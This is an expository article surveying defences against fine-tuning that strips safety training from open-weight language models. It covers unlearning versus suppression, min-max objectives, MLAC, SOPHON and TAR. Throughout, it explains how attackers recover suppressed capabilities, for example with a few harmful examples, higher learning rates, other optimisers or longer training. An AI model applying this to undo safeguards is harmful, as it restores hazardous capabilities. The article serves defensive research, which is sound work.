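# Adversarial training of language models against fine-tuning that elicits dangerous capabilities

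## Suppressed capabilities and the min-max objective

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text gives the model nearly all of its knowledge and skill. Safety training comes afterwards and changes how the model uses them. It may teach the model to decline requests about weapons or malware, or lower its performance on a whole subject such as virology. Fine-tuning is any further training of the finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own work, and attackers use it to undo the safety training. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), run it and train it further, so the developer cannot supervise how attackers fine-tune it.

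Adversarial training is one family of defences against fine-tuning that elicits dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the weights meant for release so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times. The idea comes from computer vision, where researchers trained image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures so that such pictures would stop fooling them. Applying it to weights instead of pictures creates new difficulties, and several of them are visible in the objective before anyone trains a model.

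### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A suppressed capability is something a model can still do, or still knows, but does not show in normal use because training has hidden it. Refusal training produces suppressed capabilities because it teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. A model trained to refuse to explain how to make a toxin, for example, still knows the chemistry, so an attacker has very little to teach it. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on ten harmful prompts with harmful answers can be enough to make a safety-trained model comply. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites this result as part of its motivation.

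Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of training, meant to remove particular knowledge from a model so that an attacker has nothing to recover. Often some of the knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts the outcomes into levels: behavioural suppression, where the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts although its weights may still hold the knowledge; attenuation, where the knowledge is weaker and partly recoverable; and true removal. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at the first level. *REBEL* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether unlearned knowledge can be recovered, gives the same interpretation of the literature.

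A low score after unlearning doesn't show whether a capability was removed or only suppressed. Retraining the model on the questions it failed doesn't settle this, because a higher score may only mean that the retraining taught the answers. Deeb and Roger devised a cleaner test in 2024, and Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split the material on a subject into two parts, 80% and 20%, with as little information in common as possible. They unlearned both parts, fine-tuned the model on only the larger one, and tested it on the smaller. If the score on the smaller part recovers, most of the recovery must come from information that unlearning left in the weights, because the fine-tuning can hardly have taught those answers.

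The fine-tuning restored most of the lost score. On cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, the original model scored 57.6%. RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted material towards a random vector, lowered this to 28.7%. The fine-tuning raised it to 54.6%, recovering about nine tenths of the loss. On biology questions the three scores were 64.0%, 26.7% and 49.8%, a recovery of a little over three fifths, so the word "hidden" fits the cybersecurity result better than the biology one.

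Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation for the speed. Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text, and over a given body of text they vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. The usual unlearning methods make most of their changes along the few high-variance directions, since that is where the gradient is large. Fine-tuning on related text has large gradients along the same directions, because different texts on one subject share them. In a simplified analysis that treats the network as nearly linear, the share of the unlearning that an attack reverses along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is roughly

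$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, the attack undoes the change along it in a hundredth of the steps. In their measurements the high-variance directions often recovered by more than 90%. The analysis does assume that the attacker's text shares its main directions with the unlearned text, which is a reasonable thing to assume of an attacker who wants the subject back.

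This fragility comes from where existing methods make their changes, and it can be reduced. Xiao and colleagues redirected unlearning into the low-variance directions, and their best combination on cybersecurity scored only 31.6% after the attack. That combination also used a base method other than RMU and a second technique, which removes the dominant directions from each gradient. When they added only the redirection to RMU, the score after the attack barely changed, from 54.6% to 53.9%. This approach has the same goal as adversarial training but does not simulate an attacker. It suggests that a defence may last longer if it changes something deeper in the model, rather than training against more simulated attacks.

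### Knowledge and refusal as separate targets

A defence against fine-tuning either tries to keep a model ignorant of a subject even after an attacker has trained it (a knowledge restriction), or leaves the knowledge in place and tries to keep the model refusing (a refusal safeguard). Success at one is easily misread as evidence about the other. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced TAR, which trains Llama-3 against simulated fine-tuning, and treated the two as different problems with different measures.

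The standard measure of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Guessing scores 25%, so a defence has worked if the score is still near 25% after the attack. The benchmark is a proxy because its questions test expert knowledge adjacent to the hazardous facts, on the assumption that a model without this knowledge will also lack the hazardous facts. A high score after an attack therefore shows that the model has regained the background knowledge, not that it could guide someone through making a weapon. If the score is low, the model has failed to pick the right answers, but the relearning experiment above shows that it may still retain much of the knowledge.

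For refusal the measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{number of responses judged harmful}}{\text{number of harmful requests}}.$$

In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning*, a second language model grades each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. A 4, which the rubric describes as containing explicitly prohibited content without fully meeting the request, counts as a success for the defence. A looser threshold could only raise the reported attack success rates (ASR). The rubric covers whether the response fulfils the request, but not whether its instructions would work. ASR and WMDP scores can therefore differ widely. A model that has lost all its chemistry knowledge but answers every question with nonsense could have an ASR near 100% and a WMDP score near 25%, while an expert model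 that always declines in conversation could have an ASR near zero and a high WMDP score.

TAR illustrates the gap in practice. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several protected models until they relearned the biology part of WMDP. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the TAR model took about 66 steps and the RMU model about 30, so TAR delayed relearning, but only briefly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* tested refusal instead. It applied TAR to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. The ASR on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, was 91.2%, compared with 56.0% for a model that had ordinary safety training and no simulated attack before the same fine-tuning. The first paper's result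 would not have led a reader to expect this, but the two papers used different models and attacks, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

There is also reason to expect a difference, because refusal is one habit covering many subjects, and a handful of compliant examples can weaken it across all of them. Restoring expertise in virology takes more work if the model has lost it, since the attacker has to find text on the subject and train the model on it. A developer worried about both outcomes needs to defend against and test for each.

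### The order of play

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker and defender can do, is much the same across this literature, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) states it most directly. The defender releases the weights and can do nothing afterwards. The attacker downloads and inspects them, and only then picks the training data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps. The attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still competent, so the defender succeeds if the attacked model either does not comply or can no longer write coherently.

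Longer defensive training does not guarantee protection against longer attacks. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the defender must fix a budget before release, while the attacker chooses one after seeing the result. The attacker can read in the paper how many steps the defender prepared for, then run more.

The threat model must still limit the attacker, because someone with enough money could train a new model from scratch instead of fine-tuning the released one. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with bounded compute, give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, and exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who can afford to train from scratch. The range between 500 steps of fine-tuning and a significant fraction of pre-training is enormous, and the threat model includes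 almost all of it, but the experiments cover only the low end.

### From altered pictures to altered weights

The mathematical form comes from work on image classifiers, and before that from robust optimisation, the study of choices that must hold up in the worst case. Its history reaches back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about minimising the maximum risk. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's problem as

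$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss low. The set $\mathcal S$ contains the changes the attacker may make, typically small adjustments to each pixel. If the defender drives the whole expression close to zero, no change in $\mathcal S$ fools the classifier on typical pictures, but this guarantee does not extend to changes outside $\mathcal S$.

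To defend against fine-tuning, leave the input alone and let the attacker change the weights. The direct translation is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;L_{\text{def}}(\theta+\delta),$$

with $L_{\text{def}}$ measuring how unsafe the model is after the change. The trouble starts with $\mathcal S$. For pictures the bound had a reason behind it: change a photograph enough and it becomes a different photograph, which a person would notice. Nobody inspects the weights of an attacker's private copy. The attacker does not care how far they have moved as long as the model works. And if one drops the bound altogether, the problem becomes empty. An attacker who can add any $\delta$ at all can reach any weights from any starting point, so the inner maximum has the same value for every $\theta$, and no choice by the defender makes a difference.

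Something has to stand in for the bound, and in these methods it is the attack budget. The change of weights becomes whatever $K$ steps of fine-tuning produce. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the attacker's own loss $L_{\text{att}}$,

$$z_0=\theta,\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{att}}(z_t),$$

and the defender solves

$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{def}}\big(z_K(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

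The second term keeps the released model useful. Without it, overwriting the weights with noise would be a perfect defence. The procedure that produces $z_K$ is the inner adversary, and the defender's updates to $\theta$ form the outer loop. Zloczower and colleagues classify six of fifteen recent defences wholly or partly under this look-ahead form. Another six limit the adversary to a bounded set of small changes to the weights or activations. This makes the inner problem simpler, but real attackers don't have to stay within the bound.

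The new formula has no max, which substantively changes the problem. In the image problem, the attacker maximised the same loss that the defender minimised, so any gain for one was an equal setback for the other (a zero-sum game). Here the attacker minimises $L_{\text{att}}$, for instance the prediction error on harmful answers, while the defender may care about a different loss at the end point, for instance the prediction error on refusals. The problem is then bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another with a different goal, and it need not be zero-sum. The players even share one goal, which is to keep the model competent. Because the inner adversary now minimises its own loss instead of maximising the defender's, the simulated attack may miss nearby weights that are worse for the defender.

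Real attackers also differ from one another, so a defender may simulate several kinds of attack. The natural objective would take the worst of them. Practice, in TAR for example, samples attacks from a set $\mathcal A$ and averages:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal A}\big[L_{\text{def}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

Averaging the loss over attacks takes less compute than training against the worst one, and it gives a steadier gradient. However, a defence can score well on average by stopping nineteen attacks out of twenty while offering no protection against the last. An attacker who has the trained model's weights and time to try all twenty will find the one that works.

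### Training against a weak attacker

The inner maximum is at least as large as the loss that any particular attack finds. Training against a weak attack lowers the loss that this attack finds, but it can leave the true maximum unchanged.

Mądry and colleagues measured how serious this problem is by training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, against either a weak or a strong attack. Both attacks have the same limit on how much they may change each pixel. The weak attack takes a single large step in the direction that raises the loss. The strong one, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and moves the picture back within that limit after each one.

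| Training (wide network) | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Multi-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row is by far the best of the three against the single-step attack it trained on, but it gets every picture wrong against the stronger attack. It also scores higher on pictures altered by the single-step attack than on clean ones, which real robustness would not explain. The single-step attack produces a narrow range of altered pictures, and the network learned to recognise them.

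Training against the stronger attack helped a great deal, and Mądry and colleagues had reason to treat it as close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But the protection was limited to changes of about the size used in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply just beyond that size.

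A simulated fine-tuning run applies only one method to the inner problem, with one dataset, one optimiser and one run length. The restart experiment has no easy counterpart here, because an attacker who changes the dataset changes the function being optimised, and restarts on one function give no information about another. A defence that does well against the simulated run could still belong in the middle row of the table. Only stronger attacks, run after training, can show which row it belongs in.

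### The gradient through an attack

The outer loop must calculate how a small change in the released weights would change the outcome after the attack. For images, Danskin's theorem from optimisation lets the defender treat the attacker's best $\delta$ as fixed when computing the gradient. Changing the weights slightly does shift the best $\delta$, but at a maximum this small shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

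The shortcut fails for simulated fine-tuning. The attacker's end point does not maximise the defender's loss, and after $K$ steps it has usually not reached an optimum of anything. Its dependence on the starting point therefore counts. To compute it, differentiate each attack step with respect to the released weights $\theta$. Write $J_t$ for the matrix of derivatives of $z_t$, and $H_t$ for the Hessian of the attacker's loss at $z_t$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Then

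$$J_0=I,\qquad J_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,J_t.$$

Apply this $K$ times and use the chain rule, and the true gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,L_{\text{def}}(z_K(\theta))=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\;\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K).$$

The defender can easily compute the last factor by fine-tuning a copy of the model and taking the defender's gradient on the copy. The product in front of it is harder to compute because it involves Hessians. For a model with eight billion weights, a Hessian would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store. Standard methods can multiply by the Hessian without writing it out, but they require the defender to store or recompute every intermediate version of the model.

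The first-order approximation drops the product. It takes the gradient at the attacked weights, $\nabla L_{\text{def}}(z_K)$, and applies it to the released weights as if it had been computed there. Tamirisa and colleagues borrow this approximation from meta-learning, the study of how to choose starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. The approximation treats the total displacement $z_K-\theta$ as the same for every starting point. In an actual attack, a slightly different starting point changes each step a little, mostly in a way that directs the attack toward the same endpoint. The approximation omits the $\eta H_t$ terms, which account for this correction.

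For one or two small steps, the approximation error is minor because each factor is close to the identity, but the factors multiply with each step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* introduced PATCHER, which lengthens the simulated attack. The paper proves that if the curvature of the attacker's loss never exceeds $M$ and $\eta M<1$, the error is at most $(1-\eta M)^{-K}-1$ times the size of the true gradient. This bound grows exponentially with the number of steps, $K$.

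### An illustration with one parameter

The following example is an illustration, with a single weight and no language model in it. Let the attacker's loss be a quadratic bowl,

$$L_{\text{att}}(w)=\tfrac12\,h\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

with its lowest point at $w^*$ and curvature $h$. Every step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta h$. Take $\eta h=0.01$, so that each step covers 1% of the distance left. The loss depends on the square of the distance. Let the defender simulate 64 steps, and let the attacker run 500.

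| | After 64 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance remaining | 53% | 0.66% |
| Attacker's loss remaining | 28% | about 0.004% |
| True gradient factor, $(1-\eta h)^K$ | 0.53 | 0.0066 |
| Factor in the first-order approximation | 1 | 1 |

After 64 steps, the defence appears to hold, with more than a quarter of the attacker's loss remaining. After 500 steps of the same attack, almost none of that loss remains, and the defence has failed. The earlier unlearning analysis described the same curve from the opposite perspective. Since $(1-\eta h)^K$ is nearly $\exp(-\eta hK)$, the remaining loss shrinks at a rate set by one number per direction.

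The defender could keep 28% of the loss after 500 steps in two ways. The first is to start further from $w^*$. The starting distance would have to be 80 times as large to leave the attacker as far away after 500 steps as after 64. Rosati and colleagues consider this unpromising for real models, because pre-trained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and methods that try to increase the distance have not worked. The second is to reduce the curvature of the loss by a factor of about 7.8, which would lower $\eta h$ from 0.01 to roughly 0.0013.

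But progress depends on the product $\eta h$, and the attacker chooses $\eta$. Raising the learning rate by the same factor of 7.8 returns the product to 0.01 and restores every number in the table. Flattening even makes the higher learning rate safer for the attacker, because the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent rises as the curvature falls. Rosati and colleagues make the same objection to flat landscapes in general, although they leave room for subtler ways of reducing curvature. Their own method instead makes the curvature so large that stable learning rates are too small to be useful. They then prove that an informed attacker can undo this whole class of defence by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only linearly.

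Their relearning measurements show a similar effect in a real model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the TAR model's score on the biology questions rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% over 510 steps, which on its own would look like strong protection. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the model reached 60.9% in about 126 steps. Doubling the rate to 10⁻⁵ nearly halved the number of steps, to 66, roughly as a quadratic predicts. The quadratic fits less well elsewhere. Tripling the rate once more did not reduce the number of steps further. A quadratic that needs 126 steps at one rate would also show most of its recovery within 510 steps at a fifth of that rate, but the real model showed hardly any. Neural networks have plateaus and cliffs that a quadratic lacks. Even so, the measured protection depends on the learning rate, which the attacker chooses.

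The last two rows of the table concern the outer loop. After 500 steps, moving the released weight by one unit moves the attacked weight by only 0.0066 units, because the attack's result barely depends on its starting point. The first-order approximation assumes a full unit. Its relative error is 0.90 at 64 steps and about 151 at 500, which matches the bound given above. With one weight, this error matters little because the sign is right and a smaller step size would correct the length. With billions of weights, each direction has its own curvature, so the direction of the gradient is also wrong. For example, if one direction has $\eta h=0.01$ and another has $\eta h=0.0001$, the true factors after 500 steps are 0.0066 and 0.95. The approximation gives both a factor of 1, so part of every defensive update moves the weights along directions where the attack will undo the movement.

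## Early versions that block a task in small models

The idea of simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training dates from 2022, when Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues published *Self-Destructing Models*, which later papers usually cite as Henderson et al. They observed that a public pre-trained model makes harmful systems cheaper to build as well as useful ones. For example, a government could download a language model and adapt it to identify dissidents. The usual proposals at the time restricted access, either through licences or by keeping the weights private behind an interface. The Stanford group wanted to publish the weights after training them to be a bad starting point for one specific harmful task, an approach they called task blocking.

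### Raising the price of an attack

Mitchell and colleagues considered task blocking successful if an attacker would do just as well starting from random weights as from the defended model. The defence does not try to make the harmful task unlearnable, because an attacker can always train a new network instead.

A pre-trained model can save an attacker data or compute, and the paper defines both savings. For data, fix the number of examples $n$ and compare the best results the attacker can get:

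$$E^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in F}M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in F}M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big).$$

$F$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can afford to try, $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples, $M$ measures performance on the harmful task, and $\theta_r$ stands for random weights. An ideal blocked model has an average saving of zero or less across dataset sizes. For compute, fix a level of performance $p$ and compare what it costs to reach:

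$$E^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta)=C(\theta_r,p)-C(\theta,p).$$

The experiments covered only the data version.

Later work defined the same aim more precisely. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, which must hold for an unlimited number of training steps, from weak resistance, which only has to make the attack require more resources than the attacker has. *Representation Noising* (2024) asks the defender to maximise the smallest number of training steps with which an attack succeeds. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) stays close to the original criterion by requiring that the harmful task be harder to learn from the protected model's features than directly from the input. Weak resistance remains the realistic aim, since no defence tested in *TamperBench* (2026) withstood full-strength fine-tuning.

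Training from scratch may not be the attacker's next best option, since they may be able to download another developer's unprotected model. Using it as the yardstick also doesn't show how much a defence hinders an attacker in absolute terms. Training a tiny classifier from random weights takes very little compute, so even a perfect block adds little to the attacker's work. For a large language model, a defence can greatly increase the cost of an attack and still fall far short of the yardstick. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson put the cost of Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo at $0.20. Making that attack a thousand times more expensive would raise its cost to $200, while training a comparable model from scratch costs millions.

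### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Mitchell and colleagues named their method meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC, and tried it on BERT. BERT is a language model that reads a whole passage and turns it into a list of numbers, called features. It does not write replies. To sort passages into categories, a developer adds a small output layer, called a head, that maps the features to labels. MLAC uses two heads on one BERT body, one for the permitted task and one for the blocked task. Each round of training has four steps:

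1. Fine-tune a copy of the body on the blocked task for $K$ steps, starting from the adversary's current head and learning rate.
2. Measure the copy's loss on the blocked task after every step, and average these losses.
3. Update the original body to raise that average and to lower the loss on the permitted task. Update the permitted task's head as well.
4. Update the adversary's starting head and learning rate to lower the same average.

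With $\theta_k$ for the body after $k$ steps of the simulated attack and $w_k$ for the adversary's head at that point, the defender's side of this is

$$\min_{\theta,\,w_d}\;L_d(\theta,w_d)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_h(\theta_k,w_k),$$

where $L_d$ and $w_d$ are the loss and the head for the permitted (desired) task, and $L_h$ is the loss on the harmful one. The adversary minimises the sum that the defender is trying to raise. On the blocked task, then, the two play a zero-sum game, which the general look-ahead objective does not require. Because the adversary's starting point improves throughout training, the defender cannot win simply by exploiting one badly chosen learning rate.

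The minus sign creates a problem when the blocked task has only two answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but the attacker can recover the right answers by swapping the labels. If the model puts 99% probability on the wrong label every time, the swap reduces its loss from about 4.6 to 0.01. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues gave the simulated attacker the best linear correction of the model's outputs after each step, with entries between −1 and 1, before computing the loss. The correction can reverse the labels, or it can be zero, which gives both answers equal probability and a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The corrected loss on a batch therefore never exceeds 0.69, and the defender gains most by making the outputs uninformative.

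### Blocking gender and permitting profession

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. The defence was meant to block a model from learning to predict gender while still letting it learn to predict profession. With the original text, a randomly initialised model learned to predict gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, presumably by using the pronouns, so pre-training gave almost no advantage for a defence to remove. The researchers therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", which made the task hard enough for pre-training to matter.

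The researchers trained BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, for 50,000 rounds and compared simulated attacks of 0, 4 and 16 steps. In the test that followed, the attacker received 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies and could fine-tune for up to 1,000 steps. For each dataset, an automatic search ran 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and which layers to freeze. The search favoured the attacker because it chose among the trials using the full evaluation set, which an attacker with 20 examples would not have in practice. The researchers repeated the search six times with different data and random seeds.

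With 16 simulated steps, the blocked model learned gender about as well as a randomly initialised one at all four dataset sizes, and worse than ordinary BERT-tiny. Adversarial censoring, an older technique that removes information from the features without simulating fine-tuning, made no visible difference to the attacker's results. The linear correction helped only modestly. Profession accuracy stayed above what ordinary BERT-tiny reached from a few examples, as expected, since MLAC trains directly on professions.

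Sixteen simulated steps holding against 1,000 real ones looks like remarkable endurance. I would be cautious about reading it that way.

The attacker had at most 200 biographies, so the 1,000 steps mostly repeated the same examples. The attacker was probably limited by too little data rather than too few steps. The result is good evidence that MLAC removed the head start on small datasets, but weak evidence about an attacker with plenty of text and time.

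### SOPHON on images

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, applied simulated fine-tuning to image models. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the method as an extension of task blocking, although *SOPHON* does not cite the Stanford paper. Deng and colleagues started from non-transferable learning, which makes a model perform badly on a chosen kind of data. According to the survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), most such methods did not account for later fine-tuning of the model. The survey credits *SOPHON* with formally posing this problem.

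SOPHON alternates between two updates. One simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on the restricted data, adds up the losses along the way, and uses the first-order approximation to make the released weights a worse starting point. The other trains the model normally on its original task. The simulated attacks vary in learning rate and batch size, and some replace the final layer with a random one. All use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

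Deng and colleagues found that maximising the usual classification loss made training unstable. If the model gives the correct class probability $\hat y$, the gradient of that loss at the correct class's output has size $1-\hat y$, so it is largest when the model is already wrong. They instead minimised $-\log(1-\hat y)$, whose gradient at the same output has size $\hat y$ and shrinks as the model gets worse. An alternative loss pushes the predictions towards equal probability for every class. It needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on those images, whereas the first loss blocks only the labelled task.

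In its main experiment, SOPHON trained a classifier on ImageNette, a set of ten easy image categories, and tried to stop anyone from adapting it to CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning (20 passes through the attacker's data, or 5,000 steps), the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. The unprotected model reached 84.8%, and a network trained from scratch reached 62.7%. The protection lowered the classifier's accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. SOPHON also protected a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, against fine-tuning on celebrity faces. After 20 epochs, the protected model's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

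The attacker in the main experiment used a plain optimiser with momentum. Adaptive optimisers did much better, and the researchers ran those attacks for another 30 epochs:

| Attacker's optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 20 epochs | SOPHON model, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

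The simulated attacks used Adam, so the attacker could get past the defence without switching optimisers, just by training for longer. The SOPHON model was still at 10.0% after ten epochs of Adam, or 2,500 steps, and protection would have looked complete in a test that stopped there. The Adagrad figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 32 points. Some runs evidently recovered far more than others, and an attacker can keep the best one.

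Whether SOPHON met its aim depends on whether one measures compute or data. Deng and colleagues estimate that the long attacks took about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch, so the defence increased the compute needed. But the attacker ended with a better model than the same data could produce from scratch, so fine-tuning still saved some data. By the paper's definition, that is a partial success for the attacker, and the conference reviewers listed it among their concerns.

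The protected network also seems to have kept some ability to tell the classes apart. With the two lowest learning rates tested, its accuracy after 20 epochs was about 1%. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. A network that scores 1% must be using some information about the right answer to avoid it, which MLAC's linear correction was meant to prevent.

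### From labels to generated text

In both papers, the attacker had to teach the model the blocked task. BERT-tiny could not already classify gender, and the ImageNette network had never learned the CIFAR-10 labels. A chat model trained to refuse a request, however, usually already has the knowledge needed to answer it. Neither experiment tested whether simulated fine-tuning can protect a refusal safeguard or keep a model from recovering knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed.

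MLAC and SOPHON also had to preserve only one task each, a classification task for MLAC and the model's original task for SOPHON. A general language model has to remain able to write, code, translate and do much else. Mitchell and colleagues left to future work whether users can still fine-tune a blocked model for harmless tasks, and SOPHON tested usefulness only on the original task.

The attackers' data came from the same collections as the defenders'. Deng and colleagues, for example, split each restricted training set in half and gave one half to each side. Someone fine-tuning a language model can use textbooks, forum posts or synthetic dialogues that the defender never saw, and can train small added matrices with LoRA instead of changing all the weights. Deng and colleagues tried LoRA only in preliminary experiments on an image classifier, and Mitchell and colleagues listed similar methods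 as future work.

Scaling to large models is also difficult. With 16 inner steps, MLAC's 50,000 rounds amount to 800,000 simulated fine-tuning steps, which is feasible for BERT-tiny but would take a great deal of compute for a model with billions of weights. The linear correction is a matrix with four entries when there are two labels, but it would have ten billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model predicts). The objective also needed replacing, because Tamirisa and colleagues found that negating the attacker's loss worked poorly on a large language model.

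## TAR, which trains Llama-3 against simulated fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct against simulated fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the basic plan of MLAC, which Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had tried on BERT. They changed what the defender measures on the attacked copy of the model, added an ordinary unlearning stage before the adversarial training, and reorganised the computation to fit on eight GPUs. Mantas Mazeika, who presented the work in October 2024, called it "crazy and surprising" that this worked on a large language model.

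Most of the experiments concern knowledge restriction. The researchers trained one protected model each for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, and tested the biosecurity model most thoroughly. A smaller experiment applied the same method to refusal.

### Random Mapping, the initial safeguard

TAR starts by lowering the model's score on the hazardous subject with a method that does not protect against fine-tuning. Existing unlearning methods would work here, but Tamirisa and colleagues designed their own, called Random Mapping.

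Random Mapping gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector. It then trains the model so that, on text about the hazardous subject, the activations in every layer (the model's hidden states) line up with these vectors:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{TR}}}\Big[1-\big|\cos\big(h_\theta(x),\,r(x)\big)\big|\Big]+L_{\text{LM}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}).$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the hidden states on a text $x$, $r(x)$ is the random vectors assigned to its tokens, and $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the text on the hazardous subject. Unlike RMU, Random Mapping gives every token a different vector. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The last term, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is the standard next-token prediction loss on a collection of harmless text, $D_{\text{retain}}$, and preserves the model's ability to write.

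On its own, Random Mapping lowered the biosecurity score on WMDP from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to chance, but fine-tuning attacks then raised it back to 61.6% on average. The suppression from the first stage is therefore fragile, as is familiar from other methods, and the second stage has to make it last.

### One round of adversarial training

The second stage minimises the following objective, which is the averaged form of the defender's problem with TAR's own losses filled in:

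$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal A_{\text{train}}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}).$$

The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures how far the attacked model is from what the defender wants. The retain loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures damage to the released model's general ability, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The biosecurity model went through 750 rounds of training, each with these steps:

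1. Pick one of the simulated attacks at random, and set aside a batch of hazardous-subject text that the attack will not train on.
2. Fine-tune the model for 64 steps as the attack prescribes.
3. At regular points along the way, for instance every four steps, compute $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the set-aside batch. Take its gradient at the weights as they stand at that point, and add it to a running average.
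4. Discard the attacked weights and go back to the weights from before the attack.
5. Compute the gradient of the retain loss there, on harmless text.
6. Add the two gradients, weighted by $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$, and use the sum to update the model.

With $z_t$ for the weights after $t$ attack steps, $S$ for the set of measuring points and $\alpha$ for the defender's learning rate, the update in its plainest form is

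$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\Big(\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(z_t)+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big).$$

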